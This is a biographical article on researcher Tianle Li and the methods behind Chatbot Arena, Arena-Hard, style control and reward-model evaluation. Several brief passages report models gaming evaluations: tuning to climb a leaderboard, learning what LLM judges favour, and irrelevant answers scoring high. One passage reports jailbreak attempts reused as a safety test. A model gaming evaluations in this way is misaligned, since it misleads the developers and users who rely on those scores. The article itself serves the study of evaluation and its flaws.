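# Tianle Li: work on Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard, reward models and Grok

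## Berkeley, LMSYS and Chatbot Arena, 2021 to early 2024

Tianle (Tim) Li is an artificial intelligence researcher best known for work on how to tell which language models give better answers. As an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, Li led the development of Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, and worked on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Li later joined xAI, which develops the Grok models.

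Rankings of language models matter because developers train towards whatever ranks well, so a flaw in a popular ranking can become a flaw in a model. In a podcast interview that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted in May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could stand near the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking, and that the version Meta released, without that tuning, ranked lower. A few weeks earlier, the site's operators had complained, in a statement Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference.

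### Li at Berkeley

According to Li's CV, Li studied for a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley from 2021 to May 2025 and joined the university's Sky Computing Lab in July 2023. Professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez supervised Li's work there. The CV uses the title "Research Lead", which could suggest a more senior post than Li held. Li was listed as an "undergraduate researcher" on an older version of Li's homepage, and was still applying for a doctoral programme about a year and a half after joining the lab.

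Chatbot Arena was already running when Li became an early member of its core group, which others had founded and led. The group, the Large Model Systems Organization (LMSYS), began in 2023 as a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, two other American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), came out on 3 May with a first table of ratings from about a week of voting. Its joint first authors were Ying Sheng of Stanford and Lianmin Zheng, who co-founded LMSYS and took a PhD at Berkeley under the same two professors. Zheng and Wei-Lin Chiang were joint first authors of the project's two main papers. Anastasios Angelopoulos joined them as an author of the second, which sets out the statistics of the ranking. The project, later renamed LMArena, now credits Chiang and Angelopoulos as leads and lists Zheng,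 Sheng and Li among the contributors.

A second Tianle Li works in the same field. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists both on one page, along with papers on pest detection and pedestrian flow that are presumably by other people with the same name. The papers easiest to misattribute are two on testing language models, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) and *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Both give their Tianle Li's affiliation as the University of Waterloo in Canada, and neither is on the Berkeley Li's own publication list. That list also doesn't include *GenAI Arena*, a 2024 paper on another voting platform with a name similar to Chatbot Arena's. dblp lists several of the same Waterloo co-authors on that paper.

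### How human preferences enter training

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into a useful assistant. A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No human reads most of these answers, so the assistant learns the reward model's mistakes. Li wrote in *CS Ph.D. Statement of Purpose* that the result of RLHF depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

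An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers in place of a human, usually to test those models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes LLM judges as a way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to obtain. But LLM judges and reward models both substitute for human judgment, so checking either one still requires asking people.

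### From a vote to a rank

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting with one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so a voter cannot favour a model for its maker's reputation. Answers sometimes reveal which model wrote them, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a keyword filter that removes conversations that mention a model or company by name. They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to use the same grading scale.

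Each vote records only that one model beat another. To rank the models from these votes, the project first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. In an update of 7 December 2023, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS explained that this weighting suits language models badly. Most models stay fixed after release, and the project has the complete history of games, so the order of the games need not matter.

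LMSYS therefore moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score and predicts who wins from the difference between two scores. Write a for the first model's rating and b for the second's. On the Elo-style scale that the site kept, the prediction is:

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

In the December 2023 table, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 1217 and Claude-2.1 a rating of 1118, a gap of 99 points. Rounding the gap to 100 makes the exponent −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is about 0.64, so the predicted win rate is about 64% for GPT-4-Turbo and 36% for Claude-2.1. A gap of 200 points gives the higher-rated model 76%, and equal ratings give each model 50%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. A tie counts as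 half a win and half a loss.

Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with the natural exponential, 1 / (1 + e^(ξ′ − ξ)), where ξ is the first model's coefficient and ξ′ the second's. Multiplying a coefficient by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts it to Elo-style points.

The software estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, which means it finds the set of scores that would have made the actual votes most probable. The platform shows some pairs more often than others, partly on purpose, because a vote between two closely matched models is more informative than a vote between a strong model and a weak one. The paper corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair, so the scores come out as if all pairs met equally often.

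A model's score becomes more reliable as it receives more votes. The bootstrap estimates the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a sample of the same size from the real votes, with repeats allowed, and refitting the scores each time. The range that covers 95% of a model's refitted scores is a 95% confidence interval. Chiang and colleagues compared this method with the "sandwich" standard error, a formula that stays valid in large samples even if real win rates do not follow the Bradley-Terry curve exactly. They chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals on large samples. A model's rank was then one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. The site, now called Arena, has since switched to giving each model a unique rank with a range of plausible ranks beside it.

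Researchers at the University of Michigan tested several rating systems by fitting them to part of the votes from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset of their own, then checking the results against the rest. Michigan Engineering (2025) reported that Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. They were very uneven on Chatbot Arena, where the December 2023 table listed 15,974 votes for one version of GPT-3.5 and 1,041 for a small model from Perplexity. Confidence intervals show which ratings are less certain, but they do not make up for the missing votes. The site has still kept Bradley-Terry, and the basic example in LMArena's published leaderboard code fits that model.

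### How good were the votes?

The Chatbot Arena paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It covers about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, cast by some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. The conversations were in over 100 languages, though 77% were in English. By the time of the conference, Chiang and colleagues reported over 1.5 million votes on their slide, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the count above three million in 2025. The models in the paper are now several generations old.

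Its more lasting question is whether anonymous volunteers vote sensibly. The team took a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them as experts. The experts did not know which model was which, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. GPT-4 also acted as an LLM judge. The table gives the share of battles on which each pair of raters agreed.

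| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Crowd and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

This is decent agreement, given that the experts disagreed with each other in 10% to 20% of cases, mostly over questions without a single right answer. However, the crowd's errors tended to favor the weaker model. Against Llama-2-13B, users gave GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the wins, while the experts gave it 86.9% and 89.4%. The paper attributes most of this gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The sample is also small, and it pairs a strong model with clearly weaker ones. Agreement could well be lower for models close in quality, which are the hardest to rank.

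The team also tried to catch people who vote at random. Their method compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags the user when the pattern becomes too improbable. They tested it on 25 users they had picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless prompts, and on 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 suspect users and one normal user.

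A third analysis used a clustering program to sort users' prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. With GPT-4-Turbo judging answers to 30 sample prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama-2-70B-chat 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. Easy questions hardly separate models, and Li's later work on Arena-Hard starts from that problem.

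Li is the fifth of the paper's eleven authors. In the doctoral application, Li reports having helped develop methods for analysing and validating large-scale crowdsourced data. That description fits all three of these analyses, so it does not show which, if any, were Li's own.

Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of a business or a specialist. They also conceded that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

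### LMSYS-Chat-1M and safety research

The project's earlier paper, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), dealt more with safety. It came out in September 2023, two months after Li joined, and released one million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 internet addresses. Li is the fourth of thirteen authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2024. The dataset also reflects its period, since nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, LMSYS's own model and the default on its website.

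The team collected the conversations on that website between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two anonymous ones, or compare two of their own choice. The service was free and required no registration. Users consented to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations with personal information but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 54,000 conversations, or 5%, as harmful, and the team expected the true share to be higher. The dataset contains no votes, so researchers cannot use it to rank models.

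Li's statement describes work on uses for the dataset, including safety research and the analysis of users' real attempts to get round models' safeguards. The paper has two experiments of this kind. In the first, the team trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, to recognise harmful messages and explain what was wrong with them, then tested it on 110 hand-labelled messages. Without an example in the prompt, the trained model scored 0.65 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.35 before training and 0.71 for GPT-4. OpenAI's newest filter scored 0.36, but the comparison is hardly fair because the team had built the test from messages that the filter's previous version had missed.

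The second experiment used the attempts to get round safeguards as a test. The team selected 50 of them, five from each of ten models, put them to several models, and counted how often OpenAI's filter flagged the answer. The rate was 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% for Claude-2, 34% for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, 66% for Vicuna-13B and 74% for Alpaca-13B. Models with safety training clearly did better than models without it. Smaller differences mean little, because each conversation accounts for two percentage points and the team had itself found that the filter missed much of what it should have flagged.

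*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) uses the dataset's 777,453 English conversations to study users' hostility towards chatbots. It cautions that these users were often probing and comparing models, so adversarial and explicit prompts are more common than in everyday use. The same caution applies to the safety experiments.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on 45,000 of the conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it came close to Vicuna-7B on two benchmarks. A version trained on 39,000 conversations with open models, which the team had selected by users' votes, did worse, which they attributed to the quality of the open models' answers. For the last experiment, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo score users' prompts by how well each would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness, and kept 200 of the most demanding as a set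 named Arena-Hard-200.

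## Arena-Hard, prompt categories and style control, from spring 2024

Someone still has to judge the answers to a set of demanding prompts such as Arena-Hard-200. On Chatbot Arena the public did that, with more than 10,000 prompts per model on average. Developers want to compare versions of a model many times during training. Li wrote in the doctoral application that human votes were too slow and expensive for this, while automatic benchmarks often didn't match users' preferences. Arena-Hard was an attempt to approximate the public's ranking without human votes.

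The team announced Arena-Hard (in full, Arena-Hard-Auto) in April 2024 in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), with Li and Wei-Lin Chiang as joint first authors. A longer paper in June, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), named the pipeline that selects the prompts BenchBuilder.

### From 200,000 prompts to 500

The team began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. An OpenAI embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. Clustering software then sorted the prompts into more than 4,000 topics, and GPT-4-Turbo summarised each topic. Grouping the prompts this way keeps the benchmark from filling up with versions of the same question.

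Next, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo checked every prompt for seven qualities:

- specificity: it asks for a specific output
- domain knowledge: it covers one or more specialist fields
- complexity: it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables
- problem-solving: the model has to work something out
- creativity: the task calls for some inventiveness
- technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct
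- real-world application: it relates to a practical use

Each quality was worth one point, so a prompt could score from 0 to 7. A topic's score was the average of its prompts' scores. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while a vague topic such as "Design Styles and Influences" scored low. The team kept 250 topics with an average of at least 6 and drew two prompts at random from each, for a total of 500.

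To check whether higher-scoring prompts better separated strong models from weaker ones, the team took 50 prompts at each score and compared answers from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 won more often as the score rose. However, GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers and had also helped score the prompts. LMSYS acknowledged that using language models to pick the prompts could bias the selection.

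### How the judge scores a model

A model under test answers all 500 prompts. The judge, originally a version of GPT-4-Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" through a tie to "significantly worse". *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of Arena-Hard's judge, reproduces the criteria. The judge should consider whether an answer is helpful, relevant and concise, value creativity where it matters, and look for missing information.

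LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the judge compares every pair twice, with the order swapped, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A heavy loss counts for more than a slight one. The software fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts and converts each model's strength score into a predicted win rate against the baseline, GPT-4-0314, which therefore scores exactly 50. On the first leaderboard, the newest GPT-4-Turbo scored 82.6 and Llama-2-70B-chat scored 11.6.

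### Separability and agreement

To compare benchmarks, the team also measured separability, the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on a benchmark don't overlap.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Opus | 60.4 | 57.1 to 62.8 |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 46.8 | 44.7 to 49.0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 41.5 | 38.7 to 44.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 41.1 | 38.6 to 43.5 |

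Four models make six pairs. Only the intervals for Haiku and Llama overlap, so separability among these four is five out of six, or 83%.

Agreement with confidence measures how well the benchmark's order of models matches the order from users' votes. It counts only pairs of models that the votes separate. Each pair scores +1 if the benchmark confidently puts the two models in the same order as the votes, −1 if it confidently puts them in the opposite order, and 0 if it cannot separate them. The final figure is the average of these scores. If the votes separated all six pairs above, and Arena-Hard put four of its five separated pairs in the same order as the votes, its agreement would be (4 − 1 + 0) / 6, or 50%. Because the measure compares the order of whole models, 89% agreement doesn't mean that the judge and a user would pick the same answer 89% of the time.

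LMSYS calculated both measures for 20 models. The comparison included MT-Bench, an older LMSYS benchmark, and a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses an LLM judge.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $25 |

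The rank correlation, which ignores uncertainty, makes MT-Bench look nearly as good as the others. MT-Bench put the models in roughly the right order, but its confidence intervals were so wide that most of the differences could have been due to chance. Arena-Hard's lead over AlpacaEval was much smaller than its lead over MT-Bench. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo down to Llama-2-70B-chat, so many of the pairs were easy to tell apart.

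A benchmark can separate models with high confidence and still rank them wrongly, so the team also treated each benchmark's results as forecasts of the probability that one model is better than another. They graded these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it proves right and 0.81 if it proves wrong. Arena-Hard averaged 0.07, against 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.11 for AlpacaEval. A random sample of 20,000 human votes scored 0.08, so by this measure Arena-Hard forecast the full ranking about as well as the sample did.

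The June 2024 version of the paper reports 89.1% agreement with human rankings at a cost of $25. The version published at ICML, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings at a cost of $20. Agreement and correlation are different measures, so the 98.6% is better compared with the original benchmark's rank correlation of 94.1%.

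### Hard Prompts and other categories

Chatbot Arena soon used the same seven qualities to create a new ranking. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) had Llama-3-70B-Instruct label more than a million of the site's prompts. The prompt "hello" scored 0, "what is cake" scored 1, and a request for a lettuce nutrient solution with precise amounts scored 6. About 20% of prompts scored 6 or more and went into the Hard Prompts category. Lisa Dunlap, another member of the Chatbot Arena team, also co-wrote the Arena-Hard paper.

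A language model chose the prompts for this category, but users' votes still decided which answers were better. Some rankings changed noticeably. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was about level with GPT-4-0314 in the general English ranking, dropped well below it on hard prompts, and Claude-3-Opus overtook Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Evidently, a small model could do well with voters on easy questions but fall behind on difficult ones. In the same update, the team limited the most common prompts, mostly greetings, to 25 occurrences each, which removed about 8.6% of the votes.

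Other categories followed, including mathematics, coding, instruction-following and creative writing. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, describes how they built the creative writing classifier. They wrote a checklist, had a stronger setup label a sample of prompts, and adjusted a cheaper model until its labels matched well enough. The adjusted model found 96.6% of the creative prompts in the sample, but only two thirds of the prompts it labelled creative were creative according to the reference labels. The creative writing ranking therefore includes a fair number of votes on other kinds of prompts. OpenAI's o1-mini did well in mathematics and on hard prompts but struggled with creative writing. Even so, the category rankings were fairly similar overall.

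### Style control

Chatbot Arena users might prefer an answer because it is long and neatly formatted, even if a shorter answer is more accurate. In the August 2024 post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much length and formatting swayed votes and removed the effect from the ranking. The post lists all three as equal contributors. In the application, Li describes leading the work on both style control and Hard Prompts.

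Their method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model. For a battle between models A and B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each γ is the weight voters give to one of these features. The software estimates all the β and γ values together from the votes. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same model's answer is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than its opponent's.

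The software divides each difference by the combined total for the two answers. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. The gap is also 20 tokens for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but the result is 20/60, or about 0.33. The software then rescales these values so that the weights for different features are comparable.

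LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the same post on the group's own site, gives a weight of 0.249 for length. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally strong and format their answers alike, but A's answer is one unit longer on the rescaled measure. The formula gives A a 56% chance of winning, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.249) is about 0.56. If A's answers were always that much longer, the ordinary ranking would put A about 43 points ahead. With style control, the length term accounts for the whole advantage, so the two models tie.

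The weights for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. They were higher when the team left length out of the calculation, presumably because longer answers tend to have more formatting. Controlling for all four features moved several well-known models in the overall ranking.

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 |
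| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini, from Li's future employer xAI, fell furthest. Length and formatting affected models differently. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. The post's introduction lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it rose only from 4th to 3rd.

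The main weakness of style control is that length and quality can go together. The team pointed out that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better. Style control can then take away credit the model deserved. The team hoped to run randomised trials to settle the question, because it can't be settled from the votes alone.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later added emoji count and emotional tone to the list of controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control for a rival leaderboard. Style control can change which model ranks first. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted on answers from an Nvidia model and from models that AI systems had trained. Without style control, Nvidia's model led clearly with 1,134 points. With it, the model trained by an AI system called Astra was level with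 Nvidia's, at 1,061 points to 1,054. In a short extra round, Nvidia's model won 39 of its 65 direct battles with the Astra-trained model and lost 18. A style-controlled rank estimates how people would vote if the answers looked alike, so it can differ from what they actually choose.

### Criticism of the LLM judge

The same worry about style applies to Arena-Hard's judge, which might also favour models related to itself. LMSYS tested for this favouritism in April 2024 by replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Claude-3-Opus as the judge. Scores for the three Claude 3 models rose by between 11 and 17 points, although a GPT-4-Turbo model still ranked above Claude-3-Opus. Some of the rise may have other causes, since Yi-34B, which is not a Claude model, gained 23.5 points. Every score is a win rate against GPT-4-0314, so a judge that rates that baseline lower will tend to give the other models higher scores.

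Agreement with users' rankings depended on the judge: it was 89.1% with GPT-4-Turbo but 66.7% with Claude. The team found that Claude penalised errors in coding and mathematics less harshly and was less likely to rate an answer as significantly better. On the first leaderboard, the team warned that the judge might be favouring GPT-4-Turbo's answers. In a later version of the paper, they examined this bias further and tried combining several judges.

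In the same post, the team tested whether the judges gave longer answers higher scores. When they told GPT-3.5-Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 23.2 to 29.9 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude. An instruction to be "chatty" also made the answers longer but hardly changed the scores. So length alone was not enough to raise scores much, and the detailed answers may actually have been more helpful.

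Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made a more serious criticism in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge also rated each answer on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across four judges, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, against 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They then altered the answers of one high-scoring model. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

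It is easy to read too much into the second experiment, because it used a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, and because a sarcastic rewrite affects a whole answer while a false fact may affect only one sentence. Still, a test of technical problem-solving should lower the score for a major error by more than 13%. Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's carefully selected prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking barely changed. This casts some doubt on how much BenchBuilder's selection contributes to the result.

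In their comparison of benchmarks across eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's but only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests that have known correct answers. Chatbot Arena's correlations with those two were 0.65 and 0.68. Part of the problem may be that Li's team designed Arena-Hard to predict votes, and voters sometimes overlook errors too, so even a benchmark that predicted votes perfectly would miss some errors.

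Li's team answered the concern about style by adding style control to Arena-Hard's scores. This corrects for length and formatting, but not for tone or a judge's tolerance of false statements. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported that answers unrelated to the question could get high scores on Arena-Hard and similar tests.

### Version 2.0 and later use

The Arena-Hard paper was under review at ICLR when Li applied for doctoral programmes, and it appeared at ICML in July 2025. By then the team had also applied BenchBuilder to WildChat-1M, another large collection of chatbot conversations. Li's application lists Nvidia, Google, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the organisations that used Arena-Hard as an official measure.

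Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts, mainly on software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. Developers were still using it in 2026. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), a report on a model that handles both sound and text, uses it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The report leaves style control off so that its results can be compared with other developers' published figures.

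Changing the judge also makes old results hard to compare with new ones. *LSC-DPO* (2026) points out that nobody can repeat the original benchmark's tests exactly, because OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4-Turbo that judged them. The paper retested several models from an earlier study of preference training, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On both versions of Arena-Hard, they all scored below the starting model, which had not had this training. This is the opposite of the pattern on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

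*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using the verdicts of an LLM judge. The trained model scored 90.8% on version 2.0's creative writing prompts with style control, second only to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It seems unlikely that so small a model had become nearly as good a writer as o3, and it had probably learned to produce the kind of writing that LLM judges score highly.

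## Reward models, Athene and rankings for single prompts, mid-2024 to spring 2025

In May 2024, a month after Arena-Hard came out, Li began to train models as well as test them, becoming a research engineer at Nexusflow, a start-up in Palo Alto, while continuing at Berkeley. Li's main collaborators there were Jiantao Jiao, a Berkeley professor, Banghua Zhu, who completed a PhD at Berkeley that year, and Evan Frick, a co-author of the Arena-Hard paper. Jiao and Zhu had co-founded the company, according to zhangxinyue (2025) of the news site TMTPost. In the doctoral application, Li wrote that work on benchmarks had exposed many weaknesses in models that could be addressed with targeted post-training.

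### Athene

Nexusflow released Athene-70B in July 2024 for anyone to download. *Athene-Llama3-70B* (Frick, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists Frick, Peter Jin and Li as equal contributors. The team started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, and gave it another round of RLHF.

The team looked for tasks the Llama model did badly and collected answer comparisons to target those weaknesses. Li led this part of the work, according to the CV. Li calls the result an "AI preference dataset" in the application, which suggests that language models, not people, compared the answers.

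The team then trained a reward model on the comparisons. Reward models usually learn from pairs. The reward model gives a score r₁ to the preferred answer and r₂ to the other, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = ln(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is about 1.31. The loss uses the Bradley-Terry model again, this time to compare answers instead of language models. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one.

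For Athene, the team compared seven answers at a time. Ranking seven answers orders 21 pairs, so each prompt yields far more information than a single comparison, including about small differences in quality. Li reported that this worked better than comparing pairs but gave no figures.

Finally, the team used the reward model to train the language model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes in one step.

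Athene-70B scored 77.8% on Arena-Hard, against 46.6% for the Llama model it started from. That put it between Gemini 1.5 Pro at 72.0% and GPT-4o at 79.2%, a very good result for an open model in mid-2024. But the score is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it looks, because Li had led the development of Arena-Hard and knew what it rewarded. The benchmark also used a language model as its judge, so a model trained on language models' preferences could have improved more at writing answers such judges favor than at solving problems.

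Li also helped train Athene-V2-Chat, which started from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. Nexusflow's *Athene-V2-Chat-72B* describes it as the best open model on Chatbot Arena at the time. It beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on hard prompts and mathematics, and matched it on coding and instruction-following. Those results came from human voters rather than an LLM judge.

Jiao and Zhu later joined Nvidia, Jiang reported in *Nvidia taps 2 young Chinese AI experts to strengthen research*. Nvidia also appears to have bought Nexusflow, according to zhangxinyue.

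### A cheaper test for reward models

The real test of a reward model is whether training with it produces a good language model, but training one and having people judge it is too expensive to repeat for every candidate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore assembled a set of cheaper tests, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and checked which of them predicted the outcome of actual training. Li is the second author. The application says that he developed methods to measure how well reward models match human preferences and extended them to LLM judges.

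One half of PPE consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, which 6,120 people cast on answers from 20 models. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and a little over half are in English. The reward model under test scores both answers to each prompt, and the team compares its choices with the voters' in seven ways:

- accuracy: how often the reward model prefers the same answer as the voter, leaving out ties
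- Spearman and Kendall correlation (two metrics): how closely its ranking of the 20 models matches the voters' ranking
- row-wise Pearson correlation: how closely it reproduces each model's win rates against the others
- separability, agreement with confidence and Brier score: the three measures that Li's team had used to assess Arena-Hard

The team calculated these for the whole set and for six parts of it: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction-following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar answers.

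Voters can be wrong, so the other half of PPE uses questions whose answers a program can check. The questions come from five public benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. The general knowledge questions come from *MMLU-Pro*, which the Waterloo Tianle Li co-wrote. Four language models each answered a sample of questions 32 times. The team dropped questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

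For each prompt, the reward model picks the best of K answers, and the team plots how often the pick is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. A larger K makes the set more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly. A good reward model's curve keeps rising, but many of the curves on the coding benchmark turned down. Three metrics summarise the curve: its highest point, its final point, and its average squared distance from a perfect reward model's results. Two more metrics are accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Including those based on human votes, there are 12 metrics in 12 domains.

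PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer answers. It matched 59.8% of the human votes, compared with 66.6% for the best reward model, Nexusflow's own Athene-RM-70B, and 68.6% for the best combination of LLM judges. Several well-known reward models matched fewer votes than the baseline. On the questions with checkable answers, the baseline averaged only 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so favouring longer answers did not help identify the correct ones.

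### Training with nine reward models

To find out which metrics mattered, Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that differed only in the reward model used to train them. The original Llama model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena users, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the team paired a reward model's highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a randomly selected lower-scoring answer, as the rejected one. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on such pairs.

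From 10 to 16 September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing these versions with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. The table shows the resulting scores alongside the reward models' accuracy on the two halves of PPE.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
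| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

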